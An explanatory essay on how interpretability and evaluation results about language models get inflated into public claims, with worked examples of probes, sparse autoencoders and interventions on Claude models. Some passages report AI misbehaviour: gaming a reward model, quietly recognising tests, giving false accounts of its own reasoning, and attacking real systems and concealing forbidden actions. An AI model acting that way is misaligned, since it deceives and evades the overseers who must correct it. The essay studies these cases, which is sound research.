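# How findings about AI models become public claims about what AI can do

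## What a finding states and what a public claim adds

Public claims about what artificial intelligence (AI) can do often begin as research results about one AI system. Researchers study these systems mainly by looking inside them to work out how they produce their output (interpretability) and by testing what they do on set tasks (evaluation). Most people never read the resulting papers. They learn about the results from company announcements, news reports and summaries, which often make much broader claims, such as that AI thinks, that it schemes, that it cannot reason, or that its abilities double every few months. Some of these claims credit AI with more than the evidence supports (overclaims) and some with less (underclaims). Scholars of science communication described the same change decades ago in reports about bees, missiles and school mathematics, and they introduced much of the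 vocabulary used to discuss it.

### From text to the next word

Most of the systems in these debates are language models, which are programs that predict text. A language model first splits its input into words or pieces of words, called tokens, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer recalculates each token's list based on the tokens before it, so the numbers for "bank" are different after "river" than after "savings". The list that a layer computes for a token is called an activation.

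After the last layer, the model computes a score s for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities with the formula p_i = exp(s_i) / Σ_j exp(s_j). The program picks a token, usually a probable one, adds it to the text and runs the whole calculation again. The calculation depends on the model's parameters, which are millions or billions of numbers that nobody sets by hand. During training, an automatic procedure adjusts them so that the tokens that actually come next in a vast body of text receive higher probabilities. The developers can therefore inspect every parameter and still not know why the model gives a particular answer.

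Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to close that gap by identifying the internal computations that produce a model's behaviour. A typical finding concerns a feature, a direction in the space of activations that researchers associate with a concept. For example, texts about cities might push the activation further along that direction than other texts do. In some studies, researchers also intervene, changing the activation and observing how the output changes.

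An evaluation measures the share of tasks a model solved, or the share of runs of a scenario in which it behaved a certain way. The score depends on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and settings testers use to try to get the model's best performance. A poor score after weak elicitation shows only that the model did poorly with those prompts, tools and settings.

Both kinds of research are used to support claims about three things that are easy to confuse. A mechanism is the computation inside the model, a capability is what the model can do under stated conditions, and a propensity is what it tends to do when it could act otherwise. Suppose users ask a model for a fraudulent email in 1,000 conversations, and it writes a convincing one in three of them and refuses in the rest. The three emails establish the capability, and the 997 refusals show a low propensity, at least for requests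 worded like these. Neither number shows how the model produces a refusal. A researcher who finds a feature that is active during refusals has learned something about the mechanism, but can't tell from that finding how often the model will refuse next month's users.

### Six ways a statement can grow

The scope of a result is the models, tasks and conditions to which it applies. A statement about the result can go beyond it in six ways: from one model to "AI", from one task to an ability, from test conditions to everyday use, from correlation to cause, from technical to mental vocabulary, and from tentative to certain. Extending a result to models, tasks or conditions that nobody tested is overgeneralisation.

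An invented example can carry all six. Imagine researchers who study one small language model with 160 million parameters. They feed it the names of 4,000 cities and record the activation at the sixth layer, a list h of 512 numbers for each city. Then they fit a linear probe, a simple formula that multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the products:

estimated latitude = w · h + b

The fitting procedure chooses the weights w and the constant b that minimize the squared errors on the 4,000 cities. The researchers then test the probe on 1,000 cities not used in the fitting. They score it with R², which is one minus the ratio of the probe's squared error to the squared error of guessing the average latitude every time. A perfect probe scores 1, a probe no better than guessing the average scores 0, and this one scores 0.70. If the latitudes have a standard deviation of 25 degrees, the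 typical error is 25 × √0.30, or about 14 degrees, which is roughly the difference in latitude between Rome and Copenhagen. The researchers write, "Our results suggest that, in this model, activations for city names carry linearly readable information about latitude." Some weeks later, a headline says that AI understands geography.

The reference to a specific model disappears early. "In this model" becomes "language models" and then "AI", which also includes chess programs and image classifiers that have never processed a city's name. If other teams got the same result with models of other sizes and from other makers, "language models" would be fair, but experiments on language models alone could not support a claim about "AI".

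The public claim also replaces "latitude of cities" with "geography". Geography includes longitude, distances, borders, rivers and climate, and a model could do well on the latitude of cities but badly on all the rest.

The public claim also covers conditions that the experiment did not test. The researchers obtained the latitude with a formula they had built outside the model, without asking the model any questions. Someone who hears that AI knows where cities are will expect a chatbot to say correctly which of two towns is colder in March, even halfway through a long conversation and with one of the names misspelt. Only a test under roughly those conditions would show whether it does.

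A sentence such as "AI consults an inner map to answer questions about places" adds a causal claim to the finding. The probe establishes only a correlation between the model's activations and latitude, which may come from spelling. City names carry traces of their languages, and languages cluster by latitude, so a probe that in effect distinguished Norwegian spellings from Indonesian ones would score quite well. The researchers could check this by fitting a second probe to the letters of the names alone. They could also test whether the model uses the direction w that the probe found. Adding (δ/‖w‖²)w to the activation raises the probe's reading by exactly δ degrees. If they raise the reading for Rome by 20 degrees and the model then places Rome north of Copenhagen, the direction plays some part in producing the answers. If the answers don't change, the model may be carrying the information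 without using it for that task.

The change of vocabulary is the hardest to resist, because "understands" is more familiar and less awkward than "carries linearly readable information about". The height of the mercury in a thermometer also carries linearly readable information about temperature, but nobody concludes from this that the thermometer understands temperature. In a person, understanding geography includes abilities such as planning a route or noticing that a map is upside down, and readers will assume that a model said to understand geography has them too.

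Finally "our results suggest" disappears. What remains is "AI understands geography", three words that contain all six changes.

These changes can happen in any order, and each person involved may make only one or two of them. They are not always errors, since more evidence can justify a broader claim. The same changes can also turn a model's failure into a claim about what AI can't do. If the same small model answers that Madrid is north of Paris, someone who concludes that "AI does not understand geography" is generalizing from one model to all AI, from one question to a whole ability, and from one prompt to every way of asking.

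In *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language*, a doctoral thesis in computer science, Wright (2022) argues that judging claims as true or false misses the subtle changes common in science journalism. Wright instead proposes finding texts that discuss the same information, then measuring how that information changes between them.

### How qualifiers disappear

Sociologists made such comparisons by hand in the 1970s. Bruno Latour spent two years observing a hormone laboratory at the Salk Institute, and in *Laboratory Life* (1979) he and Steve Woolgar sorted scientists' sentences into five types. Type 5 covers facts so settled that nobody states them unless a newcomer asks. Type 4 is the plain textbook sentence, of the form "A has a certain relationship with B". Type 3 adds a remark about the statement's source or standing, which they call a modality, as in "the structure was reported to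 be X". In type 2 the modality draws attention to how much evidence exists or is missing. Type 1 is open speculation, most common in private talk and at the ends of papers. On this scale the researchers' sentence about the latitude probe is type 2, and the headline is type 4.

Deleting the modality from a type 3 statement leaves a type 4 statement. Latour and Woolgar treat this as the ordinary aim of laboratory work, in which scientists try to persuade colleagues to drop the modalities and use the statement as a fact. They followed one of the laboratory's own papers, on a substance that inhibits growth hormone in rats. Other scientists cited it 62 times between 1974 and 1977. In 31 cases they used its conclusion as a fact in their introductions, in four they added new data that confirmed it, and in one they raised doubts. So even among specialists, most of the paper's certainty came from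 reuse and little came from new confirming data. Colleagues can also make a statement less certain. When one scientist described an assay, another objected that it might only be measuring melatonin, which turned an unstated assumption into an open question.

Latour and Woolgar warn against reading the scale mechanically. Depending on the context, a reference after a sentence can weaken it by reminding readers that somebody had to establish the point, or strengthen it by showing that earlier work supports it.

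The rhetoric scholar Jeanne Fahnestock applied the scale outside the laboratory. *Accommodating Science* (Fahnestock, 1986) compares research papers in *Science* with short accounts of the same work, mostly in a popular magazine from the same publisher. In the paper on a newly discovered flesh-eating bee, the biologist wrote that the bees "appear" to break flesh down with a secretion and described his observations as "suggesting" that they pass the food to nest mates. The magazine stated both as facts. It also called the bee the "only" species that cannot carry pollen, which the biologist had not said. A paper on the remarkably uniform genes of cheetahs listed four other wild mammals with low variation, including the moose and the polar bear. The magazine left these out and compared cheetahs with specially bred laboratory mice.

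Fahnestock attributes these changes to the different purposes of the two kinds of writing. A research paper has to convince sceptical experts that an observation is valid, which is easier when other observations resemble it. A popular article has to show lay readers why they should care, and she finds only two basic appeals for this: wonder (the finding is rare or the first of its kind) and application (it will be useful). Hedges weaken both. Scientists sometimes contribute to the changes themselves. In an article on hibernating bears, the lead researcher made the striking claim that the animals turn the waste product urea back into protein, but the research paper doesn't include this claim. Fahnestock suspects that scientists make such remarks in interviews, where expert reviewers don't check what they say.

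Fahnestock's most serious case concerns a 1980 paper by the psychologists Camilla Benbow and Julian Stanley on mathematically gifted children. They wrote that they "favor the hypothesis" that sex differences in achievement result from superior male ability, and added that their data were consistent with numerous alternative hypotheses. *Newsweek* quoted the hypothesis as their conclusion, leaving out the opening words that marked it as a hypothesis. Critics published rebuttals in *Science* within weeks, but the popular press did not report them. Fahnestock adds that a general audience moves quickly from "did this happen?" to "why?", "is it good or bad?" and "what should we do?", so popular reports tend to treat the factual question as closed while specialists are still arguing about it.

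Fahnestock chose her pairs to show a pattern, so they are not evidence of how often it occurs. More recent work measures the incentive behind it. Pei, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Public Perceptions of Science in Media*, had 2,101 people in the United States and Britain rate 1,506 science news stories for qualities such as importance, surprise and fun. They trained software on the ratings and used it to score posts on the discussion site Reddit. When several posts shared the same story, those framed as more surprising, important or fun drew more votes and comments, while those that required more specialised knowledge drew fewer. The scores are a program's estimates, and a vote does not prove that the voter believes the post. Still, anyone who writes for attention has a reason to emphasise wonder.

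### Who is certain

In *The Certainty Trough* (1998), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie describes how people who help produce knowledge about a technology often have more doubts about it than people who merely rely on it. People with a stake in a rival technology doubt it most of all. His best-known case is the accuracy of nuclear missiles, which a reading group's blog post, *Mackenzie's Certainty Trough, Nuclear Missiles and "Science Abuse"* (2007), summarises. The strongest doubters in that case were supporters of bomber aircraft, such as Barry Goldwater, a presidential candidate in 1964. On a graph of uncertainty against distance from the work, the trough is the dip in the middle, among the users.

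For AI, the idea suggests looking for overclaims among the people who buy, fund or build on a result, and for underclaims among those who reject the technology. But the same blog post objects that the diagram puts two things on one axis, since Goldwater's doubts had more to do with his politics than with his distance from the test range. Myanna Lahsen, who observed and interviewed climate modellers, found it hard to separate producers from users at all, and found that modellers were sometimes worse than users at spotting the flaws in their own models. Both objections have some force for AI, where one company may build, study and sell a model. Researchers also have to deal with hype. The 108 machine learning researchers whom Gallagher, Avgoustopoulos and colleagues (2025) interviewed for *The challenges and writing practices of communicating artificial intelligence and machine learning* discussed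 it as one of the difficulties of writing about their field.

### When simplifying becomes an overclaim

Popular accounts don't have to reproduce the paper. The philosopher Kristen Intemann gives science communication five goals, which can conflict: accuracy, understandability, relevance to the predictions people have to make, interest or enthusiasm, and trust. A precise technical statement may be useless to a lay reader, and any general conclusion goes beyond the data to some extent, so some exaggeration is unavoidable. In *Understanding the Problem of "Hype"* (2022), Intemann reserves the word "hype" for inappropriate exaggeration of the benefits of science or of the evidence for them, and calls inappropriate exaggeration of risks "alarmism". Other scholars use "hype" for both. The wider sense suits AI because a single sentence about a scheming model can both frighten readers and advertise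 the model's power.

Intemann argues that an exaggeration is inappropriate if it sacrifices the goals that matter most to a particular audience, or if it goes further than the evidence allows given the consequences of being wrong. This can happen without a lie or any intent to mislead. In 2016 the *Washington Post* reported, under a headline about "stunned" researchers, on a stem cell treatment after which a stroke patient walked again. The article stated that the trial had eighteen patients and tested only safety. The lead researcher urged caution but also described the patient who had left a wheelchair. Readers could easily conclude that the treatment worked, which the trial could not show.

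The harm a mistake would do can also justify speaking early. In 1998 the biologist Patricia Hunt noticed that the chemical BPA, leaching from plastic cages, was damaging the eggs of her mice. She warned the public with little evidence about humans, and industry representatives called her an alarmist. Intemann thinks the warning is defensible if one holds that a possible harm to babies needs less proof than a promised benefit. People who weigh the errors differently can agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether a statement is hype. Comparing the scope of a statement with the scope of the experiment leaves less room for such disputes, though how much evidence is enough still depends partly on how much harm a mistake would do.

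The latitude probe result can be put in plain language: "The numbers inside one small language model give a rough idea of how far north a city lies." This sentence leaves out the layer, the weights and the R², which a lay reader cannot use. It adds no claim about what the model can do or what causes its behavior, and it would not lead readers to rely on a chatbot for travel planning.

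## What interpretability methods can show about a model's abilities

Researchers do fit probes like the invented one for latitude, but most published findings about the inside of a model use sparse autoencoders, interventions or both, either alongside probes or instead of them. Popular accounts tend not to distinguish these kinds of evidence. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, a blogger's introduction to the field, calls it the science of "reading an AI's mind". *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) splits the work into three steps: divide the network into parts, propose a description of what each part does, and test the description. Many results stop after the first or second step, and how much anyone can say about a result in public depends on which step it reached.

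### Probes

Many probes answer yes-or-no questions. Suppose researchers want to know whether a model's activations differ between harmful and harmless requests. They collect 2,000 requests, label each one y = 1 (harmful) or y = 0 (harmless), record the activation h at one layer, and fit a classifier:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Here p is the estimated probability that the request is harmful. Fitting the probe means finding the w and b that minimize the sum of −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)], a penalty that grows steeply when the probe is confident and wrong. The researchers then count the probe's errors on new requests, preferably ones that other people wrote in a different style.

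If the probe gets 95% of the new requests right, the researchers can say that activations at this layer carry enough information to separate harmful from harmless requests of the kinds they tested. The probe can then serve as an alarm for harmful requests, whatever the model does with the information. But like the latitude probe, it shows only a correlation, a limit that Sharkey and colleagues list among the field's open problems. A failed probe is only weak evidence that the information is missing, because the model may store it in a form that a simple weighted sum can't read.

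### Sparse autoencoders

A probe finds only what researchers thought to label. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a second, simpler network that learns to rebuild activations from a long list of directions, d₁ to dₙ, while using few of them at a time:

f = max(0, Wh + c)

ĥ = d₀ + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

The list f holds the strength of each feature, and ĥ is the rebuilt activation. Training adjusts W, c and the directions to minimize

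‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first term is the reconstruction error and the second is the sparsity penalty. If λ is zero, the autoencoder can use thousands of features at once, too many for anyone to interpret. If λ is very large, it uses almost none and reconstructs the activation badly. Researchers commonly fix the length of each direction d at one, because otherwise training could lower the penalty without using fewer features, by shrinking every f and stretching every d.

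People or another language model label each feature after reading the texts that activate it most strongly, because the procedure itself does not produce labels. A positive result therefore supports only the modest claims that the feature's direction helps reconstruct the activations and that its most strongly activating texts have something in common.

A label for a neuron or feature can be wrong even when the texts that activate it most strongly share an obvious pattern. Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues called this an "interpretability illusion" in 2021, after studying BERT, a language model from Google. In one collection of texts, the sentences that most strongly activated a particular neuron shared a compelling pattern. In another collection, they shared a different pattern. The study is older than today's sparse autoencoders, but many labels on autoencoder features still come from reading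 the texts that activate them most.

Reconstruction error is a separate problem, which researchers can measure by putting ĥ in place of h and letting the model carry on predicting. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time at a single layer usually reduced prediction to the level of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the original computing power. Published figures could make the damage look slight. Suppose a model's average prediction error, its loss, is 2.0 normally, 2.5 with the autoencoder in place, and 12 when researchers set the activation to zero. The autoencoder then "recovers" (12 − 2.5) / (12 − 2.0), or 95%, of the loss. But the last half point of loss takes the most computing power to remove in training. Leo Gao, another autoencoder researcher, agreed in reply that this measure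 gives misleadingly high numbers. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, answered that converting loss into computing power is hard, that nobody really knew how to judge the quality of an autoencoder, and that he still expected the tool to be useful.

His team tested autoencoders on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in what users write, and they did worse than a simple baseline. In March 2025 the team announced that it was giving autoencoders lower priority. The best-known account of the result for general readers is AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), a commentary by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott. The finding damages the claim that autoencoders are the best way to find out what a model represents, but it doesn't show that their features are meaningless. Anthropic,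 which makes the Claude models, went on refining the method, and its *Circuits Updates* for June 2026 included a new variant.

### Interventions

An intervention can show whether a direction matters to the model's output. With v and u as directions of length one, the basic edits are:

- adding: h′ = h + αv
- removing: h′ = h − (h · v)v
- swapping: h′ = h − (h · v)v + βu

The numbers α and β set the strength of the change. If the output shifts as predicted, and an equally large change in a random direction does not have the same effect, the researchers have evidence that the chosen direction causes the shift.

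The most famous case comes from *Scaling Monosemanticity*, a 2024 Anthropic paper by Adly Templeton and colleagues, who trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on pictures of it. When the team held that feature at ten times its highest normal value, the model described itself as the bridge. Anthropic then briefly let the public talk to an altered version, which brought the bridge into almost everything. This is good evidence that the feature influences what the model writes about, but not evidence about how Claude normally describes itself, because the activation was far outside its usual range. The paper also reports features connected with deception, and distinguishes between knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying.

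*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) presents case studies of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The team built a more readable stand-in for the model, with 30 million features, and traced which features contributed to which others as it produced an answer. The resulting diagram, called an attribution graph, describes the stand-in rather than Haiku itself, so the team treated it as a hypothesis and tested it by intervening on the original model.

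Researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". Their graph of the model's computation contained a step from Dallas to Texas and another from Texas to Austin. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left those for naming a capital largely unchanged, as the graph predicted. These results support the claim that the model's answer to this prompt depended on an intermediate representation of the state, but it would be wrong to claim that the model reached Austin only by those two steps, because the graph also contained a direct connection from Dallas to Austin.

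The size of an edit matters when judging the results of an intervention. To make the model produce synonyms where it would have produced antonyms, Lindsey and colleagues had to push the synonym features to six times their normal strength. A model that responds only to edits of that size may not depend much on normal variation in those features. Failed interventions are also hard to interpret, because models often run several computations in parallel, and blocking one may change nothing if another yields the same answer.

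### Information that is present but not used

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a model that carried information without acting on it. During tests of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, Anthropic staff gave the model a sum whose answer is 491 and told it to use a code tool that they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The attribution graph contained a feature for "ends in 92" on the tool's output, and a feature for "ends in 91" from an answer that the model had worked out while reading the question. The second feature had the stronger effect on the model's answer. A probe for the tool's result would probably have succeeded on these activations, but it would have been wrong to conclude from this that the model relies on its tools.

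Active features can also differ in how much they influence the model's output. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, 20 of the 27 features they had grouped as multilingual were active on all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to stay in the simplified graphs for all three.

In another study, the same team examined a version of the model that other researchers had deliberately trained to exploit known biases in a reward model, the program that scores a model's answers during training. One feature for those biases was active in all 100 short test prompts in chat format, but in only one of the same prompts without it. The team writes that the model is "thinking" about the biases all the time. But the influence of these features varied with the task. Suppressing them cut the probability that the model would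 add an unrequested verse to a poem from about 48% to about 12%. When the model was asked for the best soup ingredient, its answer of "chocolate" came mainly from other pathways, although suppressing the bias features still changed the answer to "vegetables".

### Mechanisms found on chosen prompts

The most widely repeated finding from *On the Biology* concerns rhyme. The team gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a first line ending in "grab it", and the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Because a language model writes one token at a time, it could have picked a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line. When the team suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they injected "green" or "rabbit" in a random sample of 25 poems,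 the new line ended in the injected word 70% of the time.

Lindsey and colleagues give strong evidence that the Claude model they studied can settle on a rhyme in advance and write towards it, but how often it does so is much less clear. They found features representing planned rhymes in about half the poems they looked at, and say that either their tool missed the others or the model does not always plan. They call their examples "existence proofs" and a biased sample. They also report that their graphs of the model's computation gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose those prompts themselves, and even in the successful cases they believe they captured only a small part of the mechanism. A claim that scientists understand a quarter of what Claude does would be an easy but serious misreading of that figure.

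Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later repeated the rabbit experiment on the larger Claude Opus 4.6 with a different method, and could change the rhyme to "mouse" or "house" about half the time. It is now reasonable to say that some Claude models sometimes plan a rhyme. Saying that AI plans ahead would require evidence from other companies' models and from tasks other than couplets.

Other mechanisms have turned out to be narrower than they first looked. A DeepMind team spent months in 2023 tracing a group of components that seemed to carry out one task in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. AI Frontiers reports that a slight change in the task's format made those components perform worse.

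A description of a mechanism based on a single prompt can also understate what the mechanism does. Lindsey and colleagues found that a model computing 36 + 59 used a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. The same feature was active in a table of astronomical measurements and in citations of a journal, where the model had to predict a year ending in 5 from a volume number ending in 6. When the team replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

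### How a model works and how well it works

The sum 36 + 59 shows how little a mechanism reveals about performance. Claude 3.5 Haiku computes it along two paths. One estimates the total at around 92, and the other works out that the last digit is 5. Together they give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

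A model that adds by combining an estimate with a last digit may still add reliably. The method gave the right answer here, and it always will if the estimate is always close enough. Finding out how often the method works requires giving the model many sums and counting its mistakes. The model's false explanation of its method need not be a lie. Lindsey and colleagues point out that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to do them by a separate process. The result is a reason not to treat a model's account of its own method as evidence of that method.

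A model can use a sound method and still give a wrong answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a fault they call "answer thrashing", in which Opus 4.6's written calculations kept arriving at 24 but it kept giving the answer as 48. Similarly, the medical example in *On the Biology* uses a textbook set of symptoms and is meant only to show that a model can use interpretable steps to reach a diagnosis. A doctor deciding whether to use the model would need its error rate on real patients, including those whose symptoms don't fit the textbook.

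### Tools that produce sentences

Until recently, a researcher had to translate numbers or lists of example texts into words, and it was fairly obvious where the translation took place. Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, write the words themselves. One language model, the verbalizer, receives an activation h and writes a description z. A second, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards the pair for making the average of

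‖h − ĥ(z)‖²

as small as possible, where ĥ(z) is the rebuilt activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues score the result by the fraction of variance explained, which is computed like the R² of the latitude probe. Their autoencoders reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

The verbalizer's descriptions are fluent and often useful, but their details are frequently false. Given a passage on Korean dynastic history, it might name a king or a chronicle that the passage never mentions. The paper reports such false claims "at a substantial rate", which stayed about the same as training went on. Broad themes were more reliable than specifics, and claims that recurred over several tokens were more often true, so the paper recommends reading for themes. These checks cover only claims about the input text, because nobody can look up what the model was "thinking" and compare.

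The wording of the verbalizer's output also calls for caution. Before the main training, the team taught the verbalizer to write using text summaries from Claude Opus 4.5, which was told to focus on what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" where the text ends. The team acknowledges that this prompt "leads the witness", so it is unsurprising that the output reads like a report of thoughts. Because the verbalizer is itself a large language model, it could also in principle infer things that are not in the activation. Simpler tools, such as probes or Anthropic's Jacobian lens, which applies a fixed linear map to an activation, are less able to do this.

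Anthropic's announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), was less guarded than the paper. Its subtitle is "Turning Claude's thoughts into text", and it says that activations "encode Claude's thoughts". Neuronpedia (2026), which hosts a public version of the tool, says the tool lets people "read a model's internal thoughts in plain English". A journalist who follows these descriptions will naturally quote the tool's output and attribute it to Claude, but the output comes from a second model trained to describe Claude's activations.

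Numbers from the tool need similar care. The team used it to look for signs that Opus 4.6 represents a task as a test without mentioning this in its output. They took descriptions at 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript if any description referred to a test. The rate was 4% on ordinary coding sessions, which the team treated as noise. It was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model's output never mentioned a test. This is good evidence that the model can represent being tested without saying so. But a rate of 20% does not mean the model believes it is being tested a fifth of the time. The team says the measure is useful only for comparing one condition with another.

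### The dispute over the field's value

In an AI Frontiers commentary, Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that the returns on all this effort have been "roughly nonexistent". They point to methods that caused excitement and then disappointed, including the BERT neuron, sparse autoencoders, and an older technique that highlights the parts of a picture on which a classifier relies. In one test of that technique, the highlights hardly changed after researchers set layers of the model to random values. They also argue that because a modern model takes up terabytes, an explanation short enough for a person to hold in mind must leave out nearly everything, starting with the rare cases, which matter most for safety. They would rather study broad patterns of activity across many neurons, an approach that Hendrycks helped to develop.

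Three months later, Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford University, replied to sceptics in general in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025). He argues that neural networks ought to be easier to understand than living things, which biologists have not given up on, because they are closed systems that people built. He also defends the field's track record. In 2013, for example, two researchers used a new method of analysing image classifiers to find one that beat the best of its day, and close study of how models keep track of word order helped to make today's very long inputs possible. He concedes, however, that he has no success story to offer on safety. When an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter its users to an extreme degree, people noticed the behaviour and fixed it without any known help from interpretability. Potts writes that if his livelihood depended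 on assessing a model's risks, he would rely in the near term on large-scale behavioural testing.

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda, Smith and colleagues explain that the DeepMind team has moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering. The team now picks specific problems in AI safety and measures progress on test tasks that stand in for them. They accept much of the criticism of complete explanations but reject the conclusion that the field should shrink, and they invite others to join them. Much of the remaining disagreement is over what counts as success. An explanation that covers a quarter of prompts is of little use to someone who needs a guarantee that a model will never do harm, but it may be enough for someone who only needs a good lead on the cause of one strange behaviour.

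Some evidence now supports the second, more modest use. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Natural language autoencoders produced descriptions that mentioned Russian well before the model switched to it. This led Anthropic staff to suspect, and then find, faulty training examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also had AI agents work out what was wrong with the model that exploits reward-model biases. Agents with natural language autoencoders could find the root cause without seeing the training data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help in any of the set-ups, which agrees with DeepMind's result.

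Some researchers are again making more ambitious claims. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that most single neurons are readable as they are, so sparse autoencoders were solving a problem that did not exist. In Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, he estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) have one main job. A 2023 project that he started at OpenAI had found 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the 90% figure depends on the thresholds chosen. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) gives the technical case. All of these researchers work at Goodfire, an interpretability start-up. The finding matters commercially, because The Information reports in *The Controversial AI Interpretability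 Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* that OpenAI has held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership. An early outside check, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), found that single neurons usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods do. Even if the 90% estimate is right, nobody could tell from a list of those jobs how many of a lawyer's questions the model will answer correctly.

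Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in the same direction as DeepMind's. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December 2026, Lindsey (2026) wrote that for most of its history the team had aimed to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks. Over the past year it had turned to work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with new research that describes models at different levels of abstraction. One reason he gives is that newer models do more of their problem-solving without writing it down, so reading their output catches less. Another is that AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and somebody has to work out why. Lindsey says these investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, and that they call for public explanations people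 can follow. The findings from this work most likely to reach the public will therefore concern single incidents, where the evidence has the narrowest scope and people most want to know about intent.

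## Describing model internals in the language of the mind

People explaining an AI incident to the public need words for what happened inside the model, and the easiest to find come from psychology. Researchers have usually chosen these words before any journalist reads the paper. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), Drew McDermott made fun of fellow AI researchers for giving parts of their programs names like UNDERSTAND and GOAL. He called such names "wishful mnemonics" because they describe what the programmer hopes the part will do. He advised calling the program's main loop G0034 and then trying to convince somebody that it carries out some part of understanding. A programmer who starts by calling it UNDERSTAND has assumed that it does, and may be the person most misled by the name. Paine (2009), in a blog post of the same title, notes that McDermott admitted to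 making the mistakes he ridiculed.

Mitchell (2021) shows in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* that people also described later AI systems in mental terms. IBM's website claimed that its Watson program "understands context and nuance in seven languages", and the lead researcher on AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, said that late in one match the program "thought it would win". People in the field may use such phrases as shorthand, but Mitchell argues that the phrases mislead the public and the press, and can also shape how experts see their own systems.

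### Where the labels come from

McDermott's colleagues named the parts of their programs as they wrote them, but a researcher who names a part of a language model has at least looked at some evidence first. A sparse autoencoder finds a feature, and the researcher then labels it by reading the texts on which it is most active. Suppose these are a spy novel, a news report about a forged will and a forum post by a man hiding a debt from his wife. The researcher labels the feature "deception", which is a fair summary of the three texts. But the feature might be active whenever a text mentions deceit, only when someone in the text is lying, or when the model itself is producing a falsehood, and the three texts can't show that the last of these ever happens. A later paper may report that "the deception feature" was active while the model answered a customer. Readers will take this to mean that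 the model was deceiving the customer, who may only have asked about fraud.

In other studies, researchers start with a word, collect text about it and compute a direction from the model's activations. Two recent Anthropic studies worked this way. This is an improvement because anyone can look up the procedure behind the name in the methods section, but people often repeat the name without describing the procedure.

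### Injected "thoughts"

Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025) asks whether a model can report on its own activations. Simply asking it won't settle the matter, as Claude 3.5 Haiku's false account of its own arithmetic showed. Lindsey's solution was to put something known into the activations and see whether the model reported it. For a word such as "bread", he recorded the activation just before the model answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activation for other words:

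v = a(bread) − average of a(other words)

Lindsey told the model in the prompt that researchers could inject "thoughts" into it and would do so on half of the trials, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. On injection trials, Lindsey added a multiple of v to the activations at one layer, from just before the question to the end of the answer. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injection before mentioning the concept, and named the right concept.

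Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. When Lindsey injected nothing, the standard Claude models never claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials. To check whether the vectors simply push a model towards "yes", he also injected them during unrelated questions that the model normally answers "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers. Random vectors worked much less well, producing the effect in only 9 of 100 trials even when scaled to match concept vectors at four times the strength of the main test. When he left out the explanation and just asked "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", 2 of 50 answers looked like introspection.

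Lindsey defines introspective awareness by four conditions. The model's description of its state must be accurate, depend causally on that state, and not be inferred from the model's own earlier output. It must also come from an internal representation of the state as a state ("I am having a thought about bread"), not just from a tendency to say "bread". Lindsey writes that he does not demonstrate the fourth condition directly, so by his own definition the evidence for "awareness", a word in his title, is incomplete. He tested only Claude models, but he concludes in the abstract that current language models have some functional awareness of their internal states. He also stresses there that the ability is "highly unreliable and context-dependent".

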